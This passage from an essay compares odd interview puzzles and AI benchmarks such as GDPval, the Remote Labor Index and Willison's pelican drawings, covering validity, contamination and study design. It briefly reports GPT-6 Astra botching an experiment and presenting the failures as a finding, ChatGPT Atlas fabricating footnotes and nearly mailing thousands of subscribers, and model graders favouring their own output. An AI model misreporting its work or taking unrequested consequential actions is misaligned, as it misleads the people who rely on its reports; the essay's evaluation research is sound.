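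They also tried to show that creativity scores measure more than reasoning. On five tasks, telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the score change. Turning on extended reasoning in ten other models raised them by only .34. The instruction had a large effect, but some of the gain may be a change of style, since software scored the answers by how unusual and varied their language was.

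A model's rank on the general factor can also poorly predict how well it does on a particular kind of task. Kimi K2.5 came first in creative problem solving but didn't reach the top five in any other domain. Results on questions with a false premise may differ even more from the general ranking. GPT-5.4 was one of the top three models on AGC-Bench overall, but it clearly rejected only about half as many of BullshitBench's nonsense questions as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

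## Comparing test scores with real work by language models

A firm that needs a model to review contracts can test candidate models on some contracts, without measuring a general factor or asking nonsense questions. Wernimont and Campbell recommended the same approach for hiring people. Since 2025, several groups have built large tests of this kind for language models. These tests look like the work a buyer cares about, but they still need much the same checking as odd questions do. Inskeep's sewing tests also looked like the job, and they failed to predict the operators' earnings.

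### How GDPval works

The best-known of these tests is OpenAI's *GDPval*, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) designed to sample the computer work that contributes most to the US economy. They started with nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of national output. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings among those where at least 60% of the tasks were digital. The 44 chosen occupations include software developers, pharmacists and real estate agents.

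People from those occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task has a request, usually with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a finished piece of work that meets it. People reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from 220 of them, which take a professional almost seven hours each on average.

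The models then did the tasks. Mollick, in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, writes that OpenAI also paid other experts to do them. Patwardhan and colleagues instead write that each task came with a human answer, based on work a professional had produced. If the same person wrote both the request and the answer, that person had an advantage over the models, because they knew exactly what the request meant.

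Finally, a separate group of experts compared each model's work with the human version, without being told who had made which. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts could sometimes guess the author anyway, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the original results. Graders judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's. It was especially good at layout and formatting, while OpenAI's own GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Graders can still rank newer models against each other, but those scores wouldn't show how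 a model compares with a person.

Work that loses to a professional's on GDPval can still be usable. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of its work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they thought another 23% was better. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

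Experts often disagreed like this when grading. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, which is a kappa of only .42 if guessing would produce agreement half the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

### Turning a score into hours

Unlike a pelican drawing, a GDPval score can go into a rough estimate of time saved. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, checks the result, and redoes the whole task if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time needed to review its work, *H* the professional's own time for the task, and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

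*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

In OpenAI's data, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, so the professional would finish 1.12 times as fast as she would alone. GPT-4o produced answers more than 300 times as fast as a person, but it won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have raised the expected time to about 464 minutes. If the model's own time is negligible, it has to succeed on more than 27% of tasks (109/404) to save time.

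This estimate is biased against the models because it counts every loss to a professional as work that someone has to redo, when about half of GPT-5's losses were acceptable. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, which biases it in their favor. The reviewer will also misjudge some of the work, given how often the graders disagreed.

The time a model takes can now matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Someone waiting for the result might care more about saving 35 minutes than about a score seven points higher.

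### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses complete freelance jobs. The researchers bought most of the jobs from freelancers, who supplied the brief, files and finished work for each. The final 240 projects are in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The work took the freelancers 28.9 hours per project on average, although half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

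An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in the original results, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, or four projects, so Manus's lead could easily have been due to chance. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

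Later models did much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July 2026 that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Fable's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 18 projects, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The new models also ran with better agent software, which may account for part of the improvement since 2025.

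Two job-relevant tests can give very different results. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The freelance jobs were longer and more often required video, sound or 3D design, whereas GDPval leans towards documents, slides and spreadsheets. A buyer who read that a model does 39% of "real work" as well as a professional would need to know what kinds of work were tested.

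The two tests also differ in how well graders seem to agree. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether a project passed, far above GDPval's 71%. But nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. When evaluators compared two agents' work and could choose either one or call it a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time. Guessing would produce 33% agreement, so kappa is about .36. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on passing to fall as the agents' work improves.

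### A tie on the index and a gap at work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index draw on many employers. Epoch AI, which publishes the general capabilities index, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with tasks such as planning research and designing graphics. The researchers marked each result by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 65% means the model met 65% of the items on the marking guide, and 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

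Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. Hong and colleagues regard that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the finding would have been worse off than with no write-up, but the write-up could still earn marks for other items.

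In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, although the two models had roughly tied on the general index. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). None of the six models tested in the round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

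A gap like this is possible even if the index is a good guide to useful work. Suppose the index correlated .80 with performance on Epoch's tasks. Among models with the same index score, the standard deviation of performance would still be 60% of that for all models, and two tied models would typically differ by about two-thirds of the overall standard deviation. An odd question that correlated perfectly with the index would have the same limitation. A buyer could use it to identify Fable 5.2 and Astra as two of the best models, but not to choose between them.

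The size of the gap is less certain. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the November round had as many, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The average therefore understates how much of Epoch's work models can do, and it can stay flat even as they become able to do more of the work.

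Two models can get similar general scores because their strengths in different subjects offset each other. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the general index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167. A software company that chose by the general score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

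Another work-based test ranked the November models in the opposite order from Epoch's. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. They criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where the strongest models will matter most. Either choice is defensible, because an economist measuring how much office work is exposed to AI needs government and real estate in the sample, while an investment bank doesn't. The disagreement about Astra suggests that "real work" may be too broad a category for any one model to be best at all of it.

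### Guacamole by drone

A test can have an absurd subject and still sample a real task. Mollick gave several models a short pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked each model ten times to rate its viability from 1 to 10. He would have given it 2 or less. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings.

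Ten ratings are enough to show a difference on this one pitch. If a model's ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the average of ten would have a standard error of about 0.3, so chance couldn't explain a gap of three or four points. Mollick worries about gaps of that size because a company may ask a model for advice thousands of times, and a lenient model would push it in the same direction every time.

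People ask models to judge business ideas, so the guacamole pitch is closer to a work sample for a model than the manhole question is for a programmer. But repeating one pitch can't show that a model is lenient in general. A model that gave every proposal a 2 would seem to judge GuacaDrone well, but its ratings wouldn't help an investor. BullshitBench has the same weakness. A better test of advice would include promising pitches as well as silly ones, and compare the ratings with what happened to similar companies.

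Mollick, though, was interested in the models' approach to risk, not their accuracy. He points out that some companies may want an adviser that embraces risk, and for them a high rating isn't a wrong answer. The test is useful for comparing models on their approach to risk, but a low rating for the guacamole idea shouldn't be taken as a sign of general intelligence.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

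A test can be realistic in several senses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of benchmarks, distinguishes face validity (whether a test looks like a measure of the right thing) from content validity (whether it includes all the important parts). GDPval has high face validity. Experts gave its 220 published tasks an average rating of 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the experts' occupations. Its content validity is weaker, because those tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 work tasks that the researchers counted in a US Labor Department database.

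Tests of useful work should also agree with one another, a property called convergent validity. Epoch and GDPx rank Astra and Fable in opposite order, which is slight evidence against such agreement, but two models are far too few to draw a conclusion.

Criterion validity matters most to a buyer, and measuring it requires an outcome outside the test. A pilot by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, comes close to providing one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, better researchers couldn't choose the better model.

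Fable 5 also scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, by 15.8% to 4.2%. Fable is more useful in both results, but the size of its lead differs. It completed almost four times as many freelance projects, yet it made people less than twice as fast. A weak model working alone has no person to make up for its mistakes. One pair of models and one task can't establish a correlation, but a larger set of such experiments could.

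General scores are less closely connected to real tasks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* notes that scores like those behind Epoch's index lack a real-world reference point, although they correlate with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons vary enormously with the type of task. In February, Epoch AI cited METR's finding that they were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks might have had one of only three minutes on these.

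Epoch AI also argued that GDPval had failed as an early sign of automation, because models had matched professionals on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected parity to transform the economy at once, but it is weaker evidence that the test measures the wrong thing. Patwardhan and colleagues had pointed out that electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy, so models could do well on a valid test of ability long before the economic effects appeared. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that models could do whole jobs.

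### Tidy tasks and missing colleagues

Brand and Burnham's main reason is that the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's published tasks as well specified. At work, finding out what the client wants and where the figures are can be a large part of the job. OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to look in the files. GPT-5 then did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

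The tests also leave out most dealings with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that requires talking to a client or working in a team. It covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance site that supplied most of its projects. GDPval excludes work that depends on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds meetings, industry gossip and slowly gaining a client's trust to the list of omissions. Stancil said no standard test could include these things, and adding more self-contained tasks wouldn't cover them.

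Even routine work can be messier than a test. Before the larger study, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the group's website and newsletter, a task that takes him about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Current agents may well do better, but if a test grades only the finished document, an agent loses no marks for pressing the wrong button along the way.

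As models improve, their faults also become harder to mark. Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses were no longer just simple errors or made-up facts, which made them harder to describe. A marking guide can't list faults that nobody can describe. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that detailed checklists didn't work well for design projects, because a submission could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They asked for an overall judgement instead, which catches more faults but makes it harder to say why a model failed.

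A score also depends on the setup around the model. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to inspect its documents before submitting them and had it choose the best of several attempts, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. The instructions also got rid of the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files. A buyer whose software lacks such checks could get noticeably worse work than they would expect from the published score.

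GDPval requires 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each of 220 tasks, which would take experts about 2,000 hours or more if they made each one separately. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tried to reduce the work such tests require by having language models write the exams. This makes it easier to cover new occupations, but the models may leave out the parts of a job that nobody has written down, which are also the parts they are most likely to get wrong. Using models as graders is also risky, because Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work.

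The judging for Willison's pelican ranking, by contrast, cost 18 cents. At that price, even a moderately accurate drawing test would be worth running as a first screen if the models it ranked highly also tended to do well at the work. Anyone who wants to use it this way first has to run the same models on both the drawing test and a test of the work.

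## Checking for practice, leaked answers and training to the test

A drawing test that costs 18 cents to judge is useful as a first screen only until developers start preparing for it. Much of the appeal of the pelican drawing and the interview puzzle was their novelty. Once an odd question is well known, a good answer may show only that the candidate or model has met it before, and learning why manhole covers are round helps in few jobs. Practice does less harm to a work sample, because someone who practises fixing bugs for a test also gets better at fixing bugs.

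### Puzzles with published answers

Poundstone became interested in puzzle interviews when friends sent him frantic emails after their interviews asking for the right answer, according to Smart Business' *How would you weigh a jet plane without using scales?* His book published more than 35 of Microsoft's puzzles with answers. *Answers to the logic questions posed in the May 17, 2004, Guide*, in the personnel managers' trade magazine HR Reporter, explains how to find the heavy ball among eight in two weighings. Barr's review of Poundstone criticized ordinary interview questions because candidates can prepare for them, but the summary above it read "The scoop on Microsoft interviews--with answers!" In *Notes on How Would You Move Mt. Fuji?*, a reader who worked through some of the puzzles advised serious job hunters to study them, since having seen a question gives a candidate a "leg up".

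Having read the solution beforehand can be a large advantage. Suppose 30% of unprepared candidates can solve a puzzle, and one candidate in five has read the solution. Then 44% of all candidates will answer correctly, and nearly half of those (20 of the 44) will have known the answer beforehand. If the puzzle correlates .44 with reasoning among unprepared candidates, as estimated earlier for a single insight puzzle, the correlation among all candidates falls to about .32. If half the candidates have read the solution, it falls to about .21. These figures assume that people who reason well are no more likely than others to have read the solution.

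Practice raises scores on ordinary ability tests too. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled earlier studies and found that people gained about a quarter of a standard deviation on a second attempt. That would move an average candidate from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. If a firm hires the top 5% of scorers and few applicants have practised, the same gain raises a typical applicant's chance of being hired from 5% to about 8%. The gain was larger when people took the identical test or had coaching before the second attempt. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) studied 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs and found that scores on identical tests rose at the second attempt and again at the third.

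Neither study covered interview puzzles, where a leak can matter more. Few people will remember every answer to a long ability test, but anyone can give away the tennis puzzle in one sentence. Ability tests also come in alternative versions, whereas an interviewer with a favourite brainteaser tends to keep asking it.

A known puzzle still measures whether a candidate took the trouble to prepare, for example by looking up Microsoft's questions, and an employer might reasonably value that. But the score also depends on whether the candidate has friends who interviewed at the company, and the interviewer can't tell from a fluent answer whether the candidate reasoned it out or already knew it. Asking whether the candidate has heard the puzzle before, as Shockley did, works only if the candidate is honest.

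### Contamination and training on the task

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how developers may collect a benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also train a model on example sets that include similar questions, or deliberately add the test questions to raise its score. Willison has published his prompt and many of the resulting drawings, so some of them have probably entered training data unintentionally.

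Developers can't easily filter a popular test out of training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to other websites and discussion forums. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that a search of a large training collection with text up to 2022 found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, to be contaminated.

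Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, leaked answers on purpose to measure how much they raise scores, which finding a question in the training data doesn't show. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that a model could not work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Versions without the relevant fact scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language.

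Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain, which was 3.2 to 10.3 points. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh instead changed the structure of the data or the programming interface. A tester who only rewords a leaked question could therefore miss most of the leak's effect. These figures don't apply to pelican drawings, because a drawing has no secret answer and Singh repeated each training record 32 times.

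Models can also gain from training on questions that are equivalent, but not identical, to those in the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

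They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen. When duplicates made up only four in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but Olmo scored near chance on it, so this was a weak test of whether the skill transferred. Practice on similar prompts, such as a heron riding a unicycle, might likewise improve a model's drawings of pelicans without making it much better at drawing anything else.

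*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean the broader practice of preparing a model for a type of question. The researchers don't consider this cheating, since developers have good reason to train models on the tasks people will give them, but it can make comparisons misleading. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on a test of school mathematics. When the researchers gave every model the same additional practice on relevant questions, the gap shrank to about half a point on each test.

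The newer models seem to have been better at MMLU's multiple-choice format, so memorized questions probably weren't the main cause of their lead. On two other benchmarks, they had no lead until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions in that format. An employer could apply the same remedy by sending all candidates the same practice questions, which would reduce the advantage of those who had found some on their own. Outside testers often can't retrain a company's model, so they have to look for signs of practice by varying the questions.

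### Willison's argument about getting caught

Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a company that trained on his prompt would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it with other creatures and vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal the training. He also thought that any such training was going badly, because even the best models' pelicans still looked awful. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that the company was doing it, writing "we do not hill climb on svg art" (hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise a particular score).

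The argument is convincing only if a company trains on one picture rather than a whole family of them. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jeff Dean, the head of its Gemini work, shared a video with an animated pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car and an ostrich on roller skates (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). A model that had practised all of these would pass Willison's check. Poor drawings also no longer serve as evidence that companies don't train for the test, since the leading models now draw good pelicans.

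The check also has to be thorough, and Willison said in July 2026 that he had only spot-checked other animals and vehicles. Topfi, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, reported that the Qwen model whose pelican beat Claude Opus 4.7's in April drew a barely recognizable sloth on a skateboard, while Opus drew a far better one. Willison had said that a good pelican alongside a poor drawing of another animal would expose a company that trained for his test. But Qwen had also won Willison's own check, with a flamingo on a unicycle, and neither tester reported enough drawings to rule out luck. Topfi didn't claim to know whether the cause was deliberate training or stray data.

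### Castillo's grid

In July 2026, Castillo ran the same check much more systematically. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, all worded nearly the same as Willison's. He gave each prompt three times to seven models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which produced 1,008 drawings. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

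Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. This is some evidence against special training, but a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, so a model trained on the pelican prompt could still draw cats on skateboards better.

Castillo therefore used a regression, which estimates several influences on a score at once. In his version, a drawing's expected score is the sum of

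- the company's general level,
- the difficulty of the combination,
- any special advantage the company has with pelicans, with bicycles, or with the two together.

Suppose the average company scores 3.5 for pelicans on bicycles and 4.0 for everything else, a drop of 0.5. If another company scores 3.9 and 4.2, its drop is 0.3, so it has an advantage of 0.2 on the famous prompt even though it still scores lower there than on its other drawings. The regression estimates how much of that 0.2 also appears in its pelicans on other vehicles and its other animals on bicycles.

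No company had a significant advantage on the pelican-bicycle combination. The largest estimate was 0.35 points for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which could easily be chance (p = .12). The estimates for pelicans in general were all between −0.11 and 0.14. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an advantage of 0.27 on bicycles (p = .022), but this isn't significant after a standard correction for the 21 tests Castillo ran, which lowers the threshold from the usual .05 to about .002. Without the correction, about one of the 21 tests should come out significant by chance.

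The results don't rule out a fairly large effect. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale, although the p-value for Gemini's bicycles implies a much narrower margin of about 0.2. With a margin of 0.6, a real advantage of 0.6 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, and one of nearly 0.9 would be significant 80% of the time. The margins are wide mainly because there were only three drawings of the famous combination per company. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of drawings, so reducing them from 0.6 to 0.2 would take nine times as many drawings and raise the experiment's cost from about $80 to roughly $720.

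The regression compares each company with the average company, so if all seven had trained on pelicans equally, it would attribute the effect to pelicans being easier to draw. More drawings wouldn't fix this. The low overall ranking makes equal training less likely but can't exclude it. The experiment also can't detect whether a company trained on drawing in code generally, or on animals riding vehicles, because such training would raise all 48 scores together, just as ordinary skill would. Castillo calls this "SVGmaxxing" and considers it the more plausible explanation, at least for Google.

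The judge is a smaller concern. Castillo didn't test how often it would give the same answer the same rating, and it belongs to the same family as OpenAI's model in the experiment. But a bias toward one company's style would raise all of that company's scores, and the regression removes such differences between companies.

He also looked for signs that models had memorized a composition. Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination in which all 21 animals faced right, but 19 of 21 herons on bicycles and 20 of 21 antelopes on scooters did too. If each pelican had a 90% chance of facing right, all 21 would do so about 11% of the time, so one unanimous result among 48 combinations is not surprising. Photographs of bicycles usually show the right side, where the chain is, and models may also have learned that convention.

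### Checking other questions

The same method works for other odd questions. Before publishing one, the tester should write a set of variants and keep most of them secret. Each variant should change one feature, so that a drop in the quality of the answers suggests which feature the model practised.

| What changes | Example | What a model may have practised if it loses its lead |
|---|---|---|
| The animal | A walrus riding a bicycle | Pelicans |
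| The vehicle | A pelican riding a tractor | Bicycles |
| The action | A pelican repairing a bicycle | Riding scenes |
| The kind of picture | A labelled diagram of a pump | Animal scenes |

The last two rows go beyond Castillo's grid and could reveal some of the broader training that the grid can't detect. Willison has tried similar prompts informally. *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (Willison, 2026) shows Gemini 4 Argon's drawing of an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

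Walruses may be harder to draw, so a model's drop on the variants is meaningful only when compared with other models' drops. The tester calculates each drop by subtracting the model's average on the variants from its average on the public question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, recommend choosing the variants before scoring anything and reporting both scores with their margins of error. They treat a gap too large to be explained by chance as evidence of practice, but not proof.

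Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on its questions, as Angulo and colleagues explain, but it isn't enough, because a new question can still follow a familiar template. A model that can search the web may also find the answer during the test, so the tester should turn off web access or read the record of what the model did. Testers also eventually use up every secret variant. Willison called the flamingo on a unicycle a backup test that he was "burning", because anyone could train on it once he published it.

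Variants of puzzles with right answers have to change the answer as well as the wording. Finding the heavy ball among nine instead of eight still takes two weighings, so a candidate who has memorized "two" will be right. With ten balls, it takes three. For the tennis puzzle, the interviewer could let players stay in until they have lost twice. Someone who understands why 127 players need 126 matches can work out that the new tournament needs 252, or 253 if the winner loses once. Researchers similarly altered the numbers in the puzzle about Alice's brothers and sisters.

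### When models can do the realistic test

Job-relevant tests now have the opposite problem, because models have had so much practice at ordinary work. Anthropic has used a take-home programming test since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make software run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) explains how Anthropic's own models repeatedly made the test useless.

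The original test was close to a work sample. Candidates had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, using their own editor and AI tools if they wished. Hume wanted to avoid problems that depend on a single insight and to give candidates many chances to show their ability. He considers the test predictive because the person who scored far above the rest of an early group soon worked around a compiler bug that was delaying a launch. Several of the team's best performers also joined straight from university after doing well on the test. These examples are encouraging, but he gives no correlation between scores and later performance.

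By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the time limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the time to two hours. The second version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within two hours. The person who set that score had used an earlier Claude model heavily. With unlimited time, the best people still did better than Opus 4.5.

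Hume decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use it at work. He also rejected requiring candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin, because Claude worked so fast that a person trying to direct it might always be catching up, and the best strategy could be to just watch.

Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on a difficult optimization he had done at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved that too when it had longer to reason. In hindsight, he thought the model had plenty of relevant training data, since engineers working on many kinds of chip had struggled with the same problem. A problem from real work may therefore be new to the candidate but already covered in the model's training data, so the advice to get novelty from one's own work has limits.

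So Hume moved to a stranger test, made up of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics programming games, in which players have only a tiny set of unusual instructions. Candidates have to solve each puzzle with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he gave it, and colleagues who knew the problems less well than he did could still beat the model. Hume wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have", though he was sad to lose the original test's resemblance to the job.

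The new test is more unusual and less realistic than the old one, but unlike the manhole question, it still requires candidates to write and optimize code. They also have to decide whether to build their own debugging tools, which Hume counts as part of what the test measures. The test has many separate problems, so one lucky insight matters less. An employer who wanted to copy this approach would do better to test the job's skills in an unfamiliar setting than to ask about something unrelated to the job.

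It is not known whether the puzzles predict performance better than a realistic test. Hume says early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but he gives no figure, and past work is not the same as later performance at Anthropic. The engineers' work has also shifted towards difficult debugging, designing systems and checking that they are correct, which he finds hard to test in a short time. A puzzle that Claude can't solve helps distinguish candidates' work from Claude's, but it may not be a good sample of those tasks. Hume chose the puzzles because Opus 4.5 couldn't solve them, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may be able to.

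## Designing a study that would settle the question

To find out whether its new puzzles predict an engineer's work better than the old realistic test did, Anthropic would have to give both tests to the same applicants, hire without looking at the puzzle scores, and compare both sets of scores with the engineers' later work. Another employer could evaluate questions about manhole covers or spice racks the same way, and a similar study could show whether prompts like the pelican one help people choose a language model.

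In both studies, the researchers should decide what would count as success before they collect data, and report how uncertain the results are. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed for *Measuring what Matters* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, defenders and critics of odd questions could still disagree about whether a small positive correlation was real or due to chance.

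### A hiring study

Every applicant would complete a set of odd questions, an established ability test, a structured interview and a work sample. Twelve odd questions take about an hour, so the work sample should too. Different people should run the odd questions and the structured interview. Otherwise, an interviewer who liked a candidate's answer to an odd question might mark her answers about the job generously, and the two scores would correlate for a reason unrelated to ability.

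The firm would hire on the other results and keep the odd-question scores sealed, including from managers. A manager who knew that a new engineer had done very well on the puzzles might give her better projects and rate her work more generously, so the scores would seem to predict success that they had helped cause. The firm should tell applicants that part of the session is experimental but not which part, because people may not try on questions they think don't count.

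Two managers who took no part in the hiring would rate each person's work after six months and again after a year. The early rating matters because some poor performers will have left before the second. Sackett and colleagues complain that published studies often don't explain what "overall performance" includes, so the managers would separately rate how well people do their tasks, how much they help colleagues and whether they cause problems.

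### Applicants or current staff

A firm could get an answer much sooner by testing its current employees and comparing their scores with their latest ratings. This would be a sensible pilot because it would show which questions nearly everyone answers alike. But employees have less reason than applicants to try hard, and they may already know the company's usual puzzles. Range restriction will also be severe if the firm hired them partly for solving brainteasers. Job experience also improves work sample scores, which could make the work sample look more useful than it would be for choosing newcomers.

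Even if the firm ignores applicants' odd-question scores when hiring, choosing people by another measure can hide the correlation between those scores and performance. Suppose that among applicants the odd questions correlate .15 with performance and .30 with the structured interview, which itself correlates .42 with performance. If the firm hires the top fifth by interview score, the spread of odd-question scores shrinks by only about 4%, but their correlation with performance among those hired falls to about .06. Most of the original correlation came from qualities that the interview also measures, and the people hired differ much less in those qualities than the applicants did.

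Because every applicant took every test, the researchers can correct for this. The correction assumes that scores would have had the same straight-line relationship with performance among the rejected applicants as among those hired. The researchers would rely less on this assumption if the firm set a minimum standard and chose at random among the applicants who met it. This is more realistic when hiring many trainees than when filling a senior post.

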